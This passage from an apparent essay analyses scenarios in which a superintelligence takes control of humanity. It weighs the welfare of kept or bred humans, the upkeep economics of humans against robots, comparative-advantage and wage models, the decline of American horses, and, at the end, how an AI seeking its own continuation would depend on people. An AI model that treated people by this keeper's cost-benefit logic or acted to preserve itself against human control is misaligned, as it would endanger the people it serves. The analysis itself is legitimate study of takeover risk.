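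McMahan suggests a view between these. He sees little reason to create more happy people now, but thinks there would be a very strong reason if humanity were about to die out. Each additional good life might add less value as the number of such lives grows. On that view, 80 billion people at +1 could be better than nobody and still be worse than 8 billion at +5, because most of the extra people would add very little.

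The result also depends on what welfare is. If it consists only of pleasant feelings, people bred for placidity might have positive welfare without any freedom. If it also requires goods such as achievement, close relationships and knowledge, the same people might have negative welfare, and extinction would then be better on every view in the table. Asking them might not help, since a keeper could breed people who were sincerely content with very little. Someone could also think the loss of control is wrong in itself, and so bad that captivity is worse than extinction even for people with positive welfare.

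The total view protects humans less than it first appears to. As Singer observes, if it is good to create happy life, it is presumably good to have as many happy beings as possible. Other animals, or AI systems if they can have welfare, might produce more happiness than humans from the same resources. On the total view, it would then be better to replace people than to keep them.

### What the people already alive would lose

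A future can be better than extinction and still be bad for the people alive when it begins. Suppose that 8 billion people can expect welfare of +5 over the rest of their lives. A superintelligence then takes control, cuts their welfare to +1 and breeds another 72 billion people who also live at +1. The original people lose 4 points each, or 32 billion in total, while the newcomers add 72 billion, so total welfare rises by 40 billion. On the total view this is a large improvement, but everyone who was alive at the start is worse off.

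Their other prospects might be even worse. For these people, living on at +1 would be better than dying at once, while living on at −1 would be worse, at least for their own welfare. Some might still want to live on for their children's sake.

A superintelligence might also kill the people now alive and breed others better suited to its purposes. For those it killed, this would be no better than extinction, even if 80 billion contented people came after them. Some might be glad that humans would continue, just as people now care about what happens after their deaths. But, as Harari points out about cattle, the success of a species does nothing for a member whose life goes badly or ends early.

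A superintelligence could not claim that the people now alive owed it their existence, because they were born before it took control. The logic of the larder might apply to people it bred later.

Salt's argument that the unborn lose nothing does not apply to those already alive. McMahan points out that ceasing to exist, unlike never existing, can be worse for someone than going on living. The Roman poet Lucretius, whom Salt quoted against the logic of the larder, made the same distinction. He saw no harm in never having been born, but thought that anyone who has been born must want to stay alive for as long as life gives them pleasure.

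## What a superintelligence could use humans for, and when keeping them would pay

The welfare of kept humans matters only if a superintelligence would keep any. That depends on what humans could do for it and what else it could do with the same resources.

### The upkeep condition

A keeper interested only in output would decide whether to keep people by the rule that a dairy farmer uses to settle the size of a herd. Written as a formula, this upkeep condition is:

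keep a human at time t while V(t) ≥ C(t)

V(t) is the value to the keeper of that human's output over some period, such as a day. It is what the keeper would lose if the person were gone, so it can't be higher than the cost of the cheapest substitute for that output. If a machine could do a person's work for $10 a day, that work is worth at most $10 a day to the keeper, however vital it is.

C(t) is the person's upkeep over the same period, measured as opportunity cost. It rises when computers get better, even if the person eats no more, because the keeper could put solar panels to run those computers on the land that grows the person's food. Even people who grew their own food would have an upkeep, because they would occupy land that the keeper could use for something else.

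Farmers feed a cow through the weeks before calving, when she gives no milk, because they expect her to give milk again. A superintelligence that planned ahead would likewise add up V and C over the whole time it expected to need a person, and would count the resources needed to raise and train a replacement. It would also apply the condition to each additional person, so it might keep ten thousand people for some purpose and have no use for one more.

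### Power

The machines in *The Matrix* keep people as a source of energy, but feeding people would take far more energy than their work could supply. A person eats about 2,400 kcal a day, which is 2.8 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Someone who pedals a generator at 75 watts for eight hours does 0.6 kWh of mechanical work, about a fifth of the energy in that food. The real fraction would be lower, because anyone who pedalled that much would need well over 3,000 kcal.

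If the keeper burned the food in a power station that turned a third of the heat into electricity, it would get 0.9 kWh without keeping anyone. A change in energy prices would not affect this comparison, because the food and the pedalling are both energy. One square metre of solar panel in a sunny place generates more electricity in a day than the cyclist does.

Body heat is even less useful. A person at rest gives off nearly all their food energy as heat, but the body is only slightly warmer than its surroundings, so even an ideal engine could turn little of that heat into work. For a body at 37 °C in a room at 20 °C, the limit is about 5.5 per cent, or 0.15 kWh a day.

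### Manual work

People are much more useful as workers than as a source of energy. A person can climb a ladder, feel whether a screw has gone in straight and recover from a small injury without being repaired. Billions of people also already exist, whereas a superintelligence would have to build its robots.

Suppose a worker's upkeep is $20 a day and the worker does ten hours of useful work, so each hour costs $2. A robot that costs $30,000 and runs 20 hours a day for five years works 36,500 hours, so its purchase price comes to about 82 cents an hour. Electricity and repairs add 18 cents, for a total of $1 an hour. If the robot works half as fast as the person, the two cost the same for a given job, and if it works any faster than that, the robot is cheaper. These figures are invented, but they show that a robot could be slower than a person and still replace them.

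A keeper can switch to robots only once factories can make enough of them. Until then, a person's work is worth whatever the keeper would lose by leaving the job undone, which could be far more than $2 an hour. AI direction would raise that value further by letting untrained people do skilled repairs. Manual work is therefore the most likely reason for a superintelligence to keep a large number of people, at least until it had built up its own factories.

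### Thinking

A superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, but it might still be short of computing power. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21, the equivalent of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If a superintelligence needed as much computation as a brain to do one person's job, eight billion people would add far more capacity than all those computers provide.

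It would probably need much less for most jobs. A pocket calculator does long division faster than any accountant, with a tiny fraction of the computation in the accountant's head. The figure for the world's computers is also based on a 2023 estimate, and the total has grown quickly since. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, cites a long-run estimate of 10^54 operations a second, which would be at least 10^26 times the capacity of all living human brains.

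Some people know things that nobody has written down, such as how an ageing power station behaves in cold weather. A superintelligence would have a reason to keep these people until it had learned this knowledge from them or worked it out for itself.

### Data and experiments

A superintelligence could also study people to learn about human behaviour, language and biology. This assumes that it wants to know about humans, perhaps because it still has to deal with them or expects to meet other evolved species.

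Even then, a superintelligence would not need many humans. Suppose it wants to estimate what share of people would choose one option over another, and the true share is about half. A random sample of 10,000 people would give a typical error of 0.5 percentage points. The error would fall to 0.05 points with a million people and about 0.0006 points with eight billion, so adding people beyond the first million would barely improve the estimate. Studying rare diseases or unusual talents would require a larger sample, but the value of each extra person would still fall as the sample grew.

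Data from humans is also easy to copy and store, whereas a hen has to lay every egg. A keeper can reuse a recording of someone's speech or a map of their genes after they have died. New experiments would require living people, unless the superintelligence could simulate a human body well enough to do without them.

### Insurance against breakdowns

A superintelligence might keep people in case its own systems failed. A solar storm could damage the power grid, or a single software fault could disable every copy of a program at once. People don't run on electricity, so some might survive and repair the machines.

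The yearly value of this insurance is roughly p × r × L, where p is the chance of such a failure in a given year, r is how much people would raise the chance of recovery, and L is what the keeper would otherwise lose. If p is 1 in 10,000, r is 10 percentage points, and L is everything the keeper has, the insurance is worth a hundred-thousandth of the keeper's assets each year. A keeper with $500 trillion, roughly the total wealth of the world's households today, could then justify spending $5 billion a year, enough to support a million people at $5,000 each.

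Spare computers and robots in shielded bunkers might do the same job with fewer resources. So might AI systems with a different design, since they wouldn't share the fault. People might also decide not to restart the superintelligence, or use the breakdown to build a rival. Then r would be negative, and the superintelligence would be safer without them.

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) proposes a broader "insurance or uncertainty principle". Superior minds, he argues, would guard older species because some of their qualities might otherwise be lost for good, especially if a mind without a biological body could not fully reproduce human experience. Van Belle rates his confidence in the principle as high but acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports it. The principle would justify keeping only enough humans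 to preserve whatever the superintelligence feared losing.

### The case from comparative advantage

Some economists think humans would always have something to trade, even with an AI that was better at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo set out in 1817. A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other things to make it than anyone else would.

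Econlib, an American economics website, gives the example of weavers in nineteenth-century Lancashire. A master weaver could wind yarn onto bobbins faster than an apprentice, but only the master could keep up the pace at the loom, and winding took time away from weaving. So the apprentice wound the bobbins, even though he was slower.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith accepted that AI might one day outperform people at every task, but thought that most people might still have well-paid jobs, because the supply of chips would limit the number of AI systems and these would be busy with more valuable work. When he republished the article two years later, he complained that most readers had thought he was certain of this outcome, when he had claimed only that it was possible.

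The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok adds evidence from history. Machines have taken over almost all the tasks that people did in 1800, yet workers have received 50 to 60 per cent of total income for at least 200 years. Unskilled workers' incomes have also risen over the past three centuries, even though they had to compete with many more people who were better than them at everything.

This history is less reassuring than it looks, because past machines always left essential work that only people could do, so their owners still had to hire people. A more skilled human rival also eats about as much as an unskilled worker and takes about twenty years to grow up. A superintelligence might copy itself much faster, and could use the land and energy that now support people to do it.

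Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, built an online tool that shows how humans and AI systems can produce more by dividing work, even when the AI systems are far better at every task. He has acknowledged that this is not enough to ensure that people flourish.

### Counting the cost of the human

An AI can gain from trading with a human even when it wouldn't gain from keeping one. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 units of X or 100 units of Y, and a human can make 1 unit of X or 2 units of Y. The AI gives up one unit of X for each unit of Y it makes, but the human gives up only half a unit of X, so the human has a comparative advantage in Y.

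Both gain if they agree on a price of 0.75 X for each Y. The human works for an hour, makes 2 Y and sells them for 1.5 X, which is more than the 1 X the human could have made alone. The AI spends 54 seconds making the 1.5 X, 18 seconds less than the 72 it would have needed to make the 2 Y itself.

Now suppose the AI supplies the human's upkeep, and the resources that keep the human for an hour could instead run the AI for 0.05 hours. The AI would make 5 Y in that time, while the human makes only 2 Y in that hour. So V is 2 and C is 5, and the AI loses 3 Y an hour by keeping the human, even if it takes everything the human makes.

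The table shows what happens as the AI becomes more productive and everything else stays the same.

| AI's output per hour (X or Y) | What the human's upkeep would yield | Human's output | Gain or loss from keeping the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 Y | 2 Y | +1 Y |
| 40 | 2 Y | 2 Y | 0 |
| 100 | 5 Y | 2 Y | −3 Y |
| 1,000 | 50 Y | 2 Y | −48 Y |

In every row, the human has the same productivity and a comparative advantage in Y. Ricardo's principle compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both sides will continue to exist with their own resources. That assumption is reasonable for two countries, but a keeper can also stop supporting the human and use the food, land and energy for something else.

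Trade can fail even when someone else pays for the humans' upkeep. In the example, the AI gains only 18 seconds from an hour of human work, so the trade isn't worthwhile if explaining the job and checking the result take the AI longer than that. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, expects this of many jobs. He adds that people would do lower-quality work, which matters when a job uses something valuable. Few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. The work might also change too fast for people to learn it.

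A defender of Smith could answer that the AI surgeon might be too expensive, because its computers could be earning more elsewhere. This is a good reply for jobs in which a mistake does little harm. When a worse worker ruins a patient's health or an expensive machine, the savings from low pay may not make up for the damage.

Newman also points out that Smith made an exception for scarce resources. If AI became valuable enough, its owners might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford fuel or food. Smith thought governments would prevent this by taxing the owners or limiting how much energy AI could use. He may be right while humans run the governments, but this is a prediction about politics and doesn't follow from comparative advantage.

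### Wages below subsistence

The same problem can arise in an ordinary labour market, without a keeper. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, considers what would happen to pay after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He starts from a standard formula for the output of an economy:

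output = A × L^a × K^b

L is the amount of labour, K is the amount of capital, such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Since a is less than 1, the wage falls as L grows, and AGI would add to L.

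Suppose that a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, with land accounting for the remaining 0.1. If AGI multiplied the labour supply by 1,000 and nothing else changed, wages would fall to about 6 per cent of their old level. If capital also grew a thousandfold, wages would fall only by half, because only the fixed supply of land would hold output back.

Better technology raises A, and Barnett thinks this could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives. He doubts it could do so forever, because productivity growth of even 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, the shortage of land and energy would push wages down, as it did for most of history before the Industrial Revolution.

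In those earlier economies, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and employers had to pay the survivors more. AGI would remove this floor, because employers could use AI systems instead, and wages could fall to the cost of the energy needed to run them. If it also became more profitable to use land for computers than for crops, food would become expensive as wages fell.

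Barnett puts the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. He presents these as guesses, which allow for laws that might protect human workers and for some customers who might prefer them. The argument is much more convincing over the long run than for 2045, because it requires only that technology eventually stops improving fast enough and that something essential stays scarce.

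### Restrepo's model

Restrepo reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages. He assumes that AI systems will eventually be able to do every valuable kind of work with a finite amount of computing power (compute), and that the supply of compute will grow without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, in which the economy produces as much as it can and employers pay workers the value they add. For each kind of work, the amount done is L + Q/α, where L is human labour, Q is the compute devoted to the work and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour.

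He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth and may include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Supplementary work, which may include crafts, hospitality and literature, is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He finds that AI systems will eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, while humans may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

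Restrepo notes that this is compatible with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, even though the theory seems to suggest that AI systems and people should specialise. If only people produced energy, for example, its supply would stay roughly fixed while everything else expanded, and the shortage would hold back the whole economy. At some point it would be worth moving compute into energy as well. Similarly, in Ricardo's theory, a large country that trades with a small one may produce both goods and so set their relative price.

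Wages then depend on how much compute a person saves. In the example above, an hour of human work on Y saves 0.02 hours of the AI's time, and the AI makes 100 units an hour, so the human earns 100 × 0.02 = 2 units. Supplementary work that AI systems leave to people pays even less, because at a higher wage it would be worth using AI instead. Total output keeps growing with the supply of compute, but wages stop rising, so workers' share of income falls towards zero.

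Even so, Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce the same things they used to. If they don't do this in competitive markets, they must be earning at least as much outside such a zone.

That argument holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, as Restrepo says himself. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. The human in the example earns 2 units an hour but needs 5 to live, because the AI could use the same resources to make 5. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He and Barnett therefore disagree mainly about whether that supply could keep up with the AI systems' demand.

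Fortune (2026) reported the paper as arguing that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to replace. The paper calls this only an "intriguing possibility" for much of today's work. It also assumes that people still own things and buy what they like. Restaurants and live music employ people as long as human customers will pay for them. A superintelligence that owned everything might have no interest in either, which would make this work worthless to it.

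### Why people don't trade with ants

People who expect a superintelligence to have no use for humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* suggests that Restrepo's paper can be read as formalizing the opposite view, that trade with ants could be worthwhile because even a powerful party has better uses for its time.

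Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has argued for that view in detail. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, drive other insects off crops, carry glue to small cracks and check for smoke inside walls. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, and Grace supposes they might work for $5 a day. She estimates that a colony of meat ants strips about 70 grams a day from a carcass and that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh about 50 grams. By these figures, ants could clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States charges around $35 an hour.

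On these rough figures, hiring ants would easily be profitable. Grace thinks nobody does it because people can't tell ants what they want, and ants can't understand an offer or keep to an agreement. A superintelligence could talk to people, so it wouldn't face this obstacle.

Her argument shows that a weak party can still be worth trading with. But the ants in her example are useful because they can do things that people and their machines do badly, and she accepts that AI systems may one day be able to do everything humans can. An AI's ability to talk to people would not make their work worth more to it than a cheaper substitute.

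A superintelligence would not have to bargain with humans, even if it found them useful. People get honey and pollination from bees without any agreement, by moving the hives, choosing the queens and replacing the honey they take with sugar syrup. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, and still took their work by force.

A superintelligence might also pay people to get out of its way. If it wanted a valley that would cost $1 million to clear by force, and the inhabitants would leave for $50,000, paying them would be cheaper. They would survive because they could understand the offer. But the superintelligence would have no reason to support them after they left, and if force came to cost less than $50,000, it would have no reason to pay them.

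### If humans own property

The upkeep condition assumes that the keeper controls the resources people live on. This is always true of farmed animals, which own nothing. But if people owned land, shares or computers, and a superintelligence had to respect their ownership, it could not simply put the land that feeds them to another use. People could live off this property even if their work was worth very little, and any wages would add to that income.

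In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence. They still think most people would probably be much better off, because people also earn income from investments. In the earlier example, someone who earned 2 units an hour and needed 5 could get by if their property brought in another 3. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this future.

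Many people own too little for this to work. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income out of the returns to compute, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing what it earns. If AI systems bid up the price of farmland, its owners would become richer, while people who had to buy their food might go hungry.

Property rights, like any other legal protection, would help people only while someone could enforce them. Without enforcement, a superintelligence that didn't care about people's rights could take their land and computers. The people who had lived on the income from that property would then have to be useful enough to justify the resources needed to keep them.

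## What happened to animals when substitutes appeared

Horses are the clearest case of people replacing a useful animal. They pulled ploughs, carts and guns for centuries, and then engines took over almost all of that work within a lifetime. The records are especially good for the United States, where census-takers had counted horses since 1840.

### The decline of the American horse

The first machines to compete with horses increased the demand for them. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, explains in an interview that railways replaced horses on long routes but carried so many more people and goods that the short trips at either end needed more horses. Early in 1830, before the railway opened, 29 stagecoaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 only one did. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and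 1901.

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a study of how the tractor spread. The table gives later figures from *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007).

| Year | Horses and mules | Change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | +5% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | −25% |
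| 1940 | 13.9 million | −26% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | −45% |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | −59% |

*The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives slightly different totals of almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and under 3.4 million in 1958. In both sets of figures, the population shrank faster as it got smaller. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that by 1954 farms had about 4.7 million tractors and 4.1 million horses and mules.

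### How the tractor replaced the horse

Early tractors could do only some of a horse's jobs. Olmstead and Rhode describe the petrol tractors of the 1900s as "behemoths" that could plough and harrow but could not weed between rows of crops or power the machines they towed. The Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could work among growing crops. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors much better at hauling. Within six years, 95 per cent of new American tractors had them. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

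Until then, many farmers used both tractors and draft animals. In 1940 about 23 per cent of farms had a tractor, and four-fifths of those also had horses or mules. Only 4.5 per cent of all farms had a tractor and no horses or mules. By 1954 that share had risen to 38 per cent.

Competition from tractors also made horses cheaper. After adjusting for inflation, a grown horse in 1925 was worth less than half what it was in 1915. Feed prices fell too, partly because tractors helped farmers grow more. Horses therefore remained a sensible choice for some farmers, especially in the South, where tractors suited to cotton were only just appearing. In California, Caterpillar tractor dealers took horses as trade-ins and shipped them to the South to reduce the local supply.

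Breeders responded to the lower prices long before most of the horses were gone. Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one from birth, a ratio they called "Dobbin's q" after Tobin's q, the ratio of an asset's price to its replacement cost. When Dobbin's q is below one, buying a grown horse is cheaper than raising a foal. They found that a lasting 10 per cent fall in the ratio cut the number of foals, relative to the size of the herd, by about 7 to 9 per cent.

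By the mid-1920s most of the main breeding states had less than a third as many licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) as ten years earlier. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to keep the population steady. The average age of American horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

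Horses still supplied about 60 per cent of the pulling power on farms in 1930, but they had made up only 15 to 30 per cent of farmers' new investment in power since the mid-1920s. Counting horses alone would therefore have understated how far farmers had already moved away from them.

Growing feed for the horses took about 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed cropland to grow crops for people. Dairy cows and beef cattle took over most of the 80 million acres of pasture that farm horses had grazed.

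At first, few of the unwanted horses went to slaughter. Many farmers were attached to their horses and kept the old ones after buying a tractor, which Olmstead and Rhode think slowed the shift to tractors. In 1940 federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000 horses and mules, equal to 6 per cent of that year's fall in the population. In 1956 the figure was 49 per cent, and most of the meat became dog and cat food. These percentages compare slaughter with the net fall in population, so they do not show what share of the animals that died were slaughtered.

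By 1956, according to Csorba's survey, farmers used horses mainly to pull light equipment such as planters and cultivators. Horses still pulled the planter on 12 per cent of the land sown with corn and cotton planters. About a third of farms used a horse or mule on at least one day that year, but two-thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days. The remaining animals were most numerous in the South, where a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually could not afford a tractor.

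### Whether 90 per cent disappeared in twenty years

Andy Jones, an early researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used this history in *Horses* (2025), a five-minute talk about automation. He said engines had improved for two centuries, and for the first 120 years horses "didn't notice at all". Then 90 per cent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. He concluded that engines had become equivalent to horses suddenly, despite their steady progress.

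The official figures do not support those dates. The number of horses and mules fell by 60 per cent between 1930 and 1950. Horses alone also fell by 60 per cent, from 13.5 million to 5.4 million, according to the census counts in USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*. A fall of nearly 90 per cent took about forty years, from 1920 to 1960. Jones also says that 93 per cent of the 25 million horses of 1920 had gone "not very long after", but the total in 1960 was only 88 per cent lower than in 1920.

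Something close to what he describes did happen to horses that worked away from farms, many of them in cities and mines. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that their number fell 89 per cent, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. Motor vehicles probably replaced these horses sooner than farm horses because much of their work was hauling, which the vehicles could soon do, while farm horses had many different jobs.

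Jones's larger point, that equivalence comes suddenly, is partly right. Tractors caught up with farm horses one job at a time over about thirty years, so the change was gradual for the farm as a whole but could be sudden for a single job. Jones's example from his own work also concerns a single job, answering new colleagues' questions. He and other long-serving staff used to answer about 4,000 a month. Six months after Claude, Anthropic's AI system, began answering some of them, the number coming to Jones had fallen by 80 per cent. He thinks horses had two decades, though they actually had about four. He hopes people will get two decades as well, but expects much less.

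### Why some horses remain

The Department of Agriculture stopped collecting the figures after 1960, according to Marketplace (2013). Kilby thinks the number of horses was lowest in the 1950s, when farms had mostly stopped using them but few people yet kept them for pleasure. The American Horse Council, which lobbies for the horse industry, estimated that the country had 9.2 million horses in 2003. Of these, 3.9 million were for recreation, 2.7 million for showing, 0.8 million for racing and 1.8 million for other purposes, according to USEF, the governing body for American horse sports.

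The council's 2023 survey put the number of horses at 6.7 million, according to EquiManagement's *Business Briefs*. It is hard to know whether the population really fell in those twenty years. Oklahoma State University Extension warns against comparing different surveys, which gave totals of 4 million and 6.9 million for the same year, 1996. But there are clearly more horses now than in 1960 and far fewer than in 1918.

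In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, another essay in the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to people who take comfort from the survival of some horses. They argue that, apart from a small number that stayed useful, the remaining horses survive because people like them, so humans would need an AI that cared about them in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if humans lost the same share of their population as horses did, it would be the worst thing that has ever happened.

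Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that there would be even fewer horses if people could buy artificial ones that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more loving. If they are right, many riders want the ride and the company more than the horse itself, so a good enough machine could replace the horse here too. Someone who pays to look after a horse too lame to ride is different, because she cares about that horse. The surveys do not show how many owners are like her, so the number of horses kept for their own sake could be much smaller than 6.7 million.

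Lowenstein points out that people were fond of horses throughout the decline, but not fond enough to keep setting aside huge areas of land for their feed. The later recovery did not help the horses that farmers had already sent to slaughter.

### Fire horses, turnspit dogs and insulin

New York's fire department retired its last horses in 1922. A post on Microsoft's blog describes how the final team of five wore wreaths of flowers for its last run, and quotes a newspaper that called the fire horse a delight to three generations of small boys. The city replaced the horses despite this affection because it had kept them to pull engines to fires. Horses had earlier replaced the teams of men and boys who pulled the engines, despite fierce opposition from traditionalists.

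From the sixteenth century, British cooks used short-legged turnspit dogs, which ran inside a wheel to turn meat over the kitchen fire. Mechanical spits later did the job more cheaply, and by about 1900 the dogs had died out. Few people had wanted turnspits as pets, so nobody had much reason to keep breeding them.

A substitute can also leave the number of animals unchanged, as happened with insulin. Starting in the 1920s, drug companies extracted insulin for people with diabetes from the pancreases of slaughtered pigs and cattle. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria, which later replaced most animal insulin. The switch had no noticeable effect on the number of pigs and cattle, because farmers raised them for meat and the pancreas was a by-product.

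A superintelligence that kept people for several purposes could likewise find a substitute for one of them and still keep just as many people.

### Why chickens are still increasing

Nobody has yet found a cheaper way to produce chicken meat than raising chickens, so the number of chickens is still growing. Winston Churchill predicted 95 years ago that in about fifty years people would escape "the absurdity of growing a whole chicken" by growing the breast or wing separately (Flynn 2026, *Sunday Edition*).

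Companies can now do a version of what he described by growing animal cells in a nutrient liquid to make cultivated meat. Singapore approved the first such product for sale in 2020, and the United States authorised two Californian companies to sell cultivated chicken in 2023. Two American restaurants served it briefly. By April 2026, however, nobody in the United States was producing cultivated meat for sale, according to a legislative tracker cited in Ojo's *8 States Now Ban Lab-Grown Meat*.

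Reliable prices for cultivated meat are hard to find because so little of it has reached shops. Opeyemi's *Lab-Grown Meat Is Hitting Grocery Shelves* describes a one-day sale at a shop in Berkeley, California, in November 2025, where a packet of eight meatballs cost $13.99. The meatballs were plant protein mixed with cultivated pork fat, so this is not the price of pure cultivated meat. A company can also sell at a loss for a day to attract attention. Perishable News' *States Try to Snuff Out Lab-Grown Meat Before It Really Starts* (2026) suggests that cultivated meat could be widely available in American supermarkets in 10 to 15 years.

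Five cultivated products have passed federal review in the United States, according to *The Status of Cell-Cultured Meat Regulations*, a newsletter article that favours traditional farming. But eight states now restrict them: Florida, Alabama, Mississippi, Montana, Indiana, Nebraska, Texas and South Dakota. Three restrictions are temporary. Indiana's and Texas's end in 2027, and South Dakota's runs from July 2026 to June 2031. South Dakota's governor had vetoed a bill that would in effect have made the ban permanent.

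Companies are challenging some of the bans on cell-cultured meat in court. According to *The Status of Cell-Cultured Meat Regulations*, they lost their main argument in March 2026, when appeal judges ruled that federal law does not stop Florida from banning the product. Other claims are still pending.

Many of these states have large cattle industries, and the bans protect farmers from a competitor that barely exists yet. The animals benefit only in the sense that more of them will exist. The Horse Association of America also tried to resist a substitute, the tractor. It blamed tractors for farm bankruptcies in the early 1920s, because farmers who had once bred their own horses and grown their own feed now had to buy machines and fuel. The campaign did not stop farmers from buying tractors.

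If cultivated meat became much cheaper than chicken, bans on it might delay the switch but would be hard to maintain everywhere. Workers could ask for similar laws against AI, which would also depend on enforcement.

### The last job

An animal can lose much of its work and still be worth keeping. Suppose a small farm has one horse, which costs $100 a year to keep. Its ploughing is worth $60 a year, its hauling $50 and its weeding between the rows $120. The farmer then gets a tractor that ploughs and hauls for almost nothing. The horse's weeding is still worth more than its upkeep, so the farmer keeps it. When a better tractor can weed too, the horse is no longer worth its upkeep, even though it weeds as well as before.

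This farm kept all its horses when the tractor took over the first two jobs, then gave them all up when it took over the third. A larger farm with six horses might have sold four of them when the tractor took over the ploughing and hauling. This is why the number of horses fell gradually across the country, even though a single farm could lose all of its horses at once.

How long an animal has been useful is therefore poor evidence of how much longer it will stay useful. That depends on how hard its last important job is for a machine. Humans could similarly lose nearly all their work to AI systems, remain worth keeping for one task, and then lose that task within a few years.

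The keeper can also change the work to suit the substitute. In a 1916 study of Illinois farms, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had taken on more land, 120 acres on average, which created more work for the tractor. A superintelligence could go further and redesign buildings and machines so that robots could repair them. A job that only people can do today might then disappear before any robot could do it in its present form.

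Cheaper horses and feed kept some horses in work for longer, and cheap labour could do the same for people. If people would work for very little, a superintelligence would have less reason to build robots quickly. But people might live worse as a result of being cheaper to use.

### Why workers did not go the way of horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses as early as the 1960s. He feared that machines would end the need for human labour, as tractors had ended the need for draft animals. American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982, which seemed to support him, but it soon fell and has exceeded its 1982 peak only briefly, during the pandemic in 2020. Median wages, adjusted for inflation, have still grown since the late 1970s, though slowly.

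The tractor is a useful test of Leontief's comparison because it replaced farm workers as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it had reduced the need for farm labour by the equivalent of 1.7 million full-time workers, about a quarter of the number then working on farms. Many people who left farming found jobs in towns, but horses no longer needed for ploughing could not learn those jobs.

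People could move to other jobs because machines had left them plenty of work. As machines made goods cheaper, people had more money to spend on other things, and making those things created new jobs. Horses had also gained work when railways created more short trips, but they lost it once engines could do both the new jobs and the old ones. AI that could do all human work more cheaply would put people in the same position, because it could do any new job too. Retraining would not help them if AI systems could learn the new work faster.

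In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) says that the fate of horses was one of the most common objections to his claim that human labour would keep its value. The objection is that horses must have had a comparative advantage in something even after engines improved, yet their population collapsed. The reply that people can do many more kinds of work than horses is strong when machines do only some human work, but much weaker if a machine can do all of it.

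People also had advantages that did not depend on their skills. They owned savings and houses, they could vote for unemployment benefits, and no owner decided how many of them should exist. An unemployed worker could live on savings, family support or benefits while looking for another job, whereas a farmer who had no work for a horse could sell it for slaughter or not breed another. These advantages could survive the arrival of AI that does all human work, but only if people kept their property and political power.

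The cost of keeping people might also fall more than the cost of keeping horses did. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses still took a lot of labor to look after. American farmers spent 792 million hours looking after their horses and mules in 1944, or about 63 hours per animal. A superintelligence might make food, housing and medical care all much cheaper, so people could remain worth keeping even if they produced too little to have saved a horse. But they would still take up land that a keeper might want for something else, as farmers wanted the horses' pasture for cattle.

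## How long AI systems would need humans

Tractors took over the horse's work, but people still had to build, fuel and repair them. AI systems depend on people in the same way today. While that lasts, an AI that wanted to go on existing would have to keep many people alive and working, whether or not it cared about them.

### What AI systems depend on people for

An AI system runs on chips in a data centre, and the chips need electricity. People operate the power stations, repair the grid and make the spare parts. The chips also wear out. Processors that run AI last about five to seven years, according to a post by the research group AI Impacts. If they last six years and a data centre has equal numbers of every age, then without new supplies it would lose a sixth of its original chips each year and have none left after six years. A power cut would probably stop the data centre much sooner.

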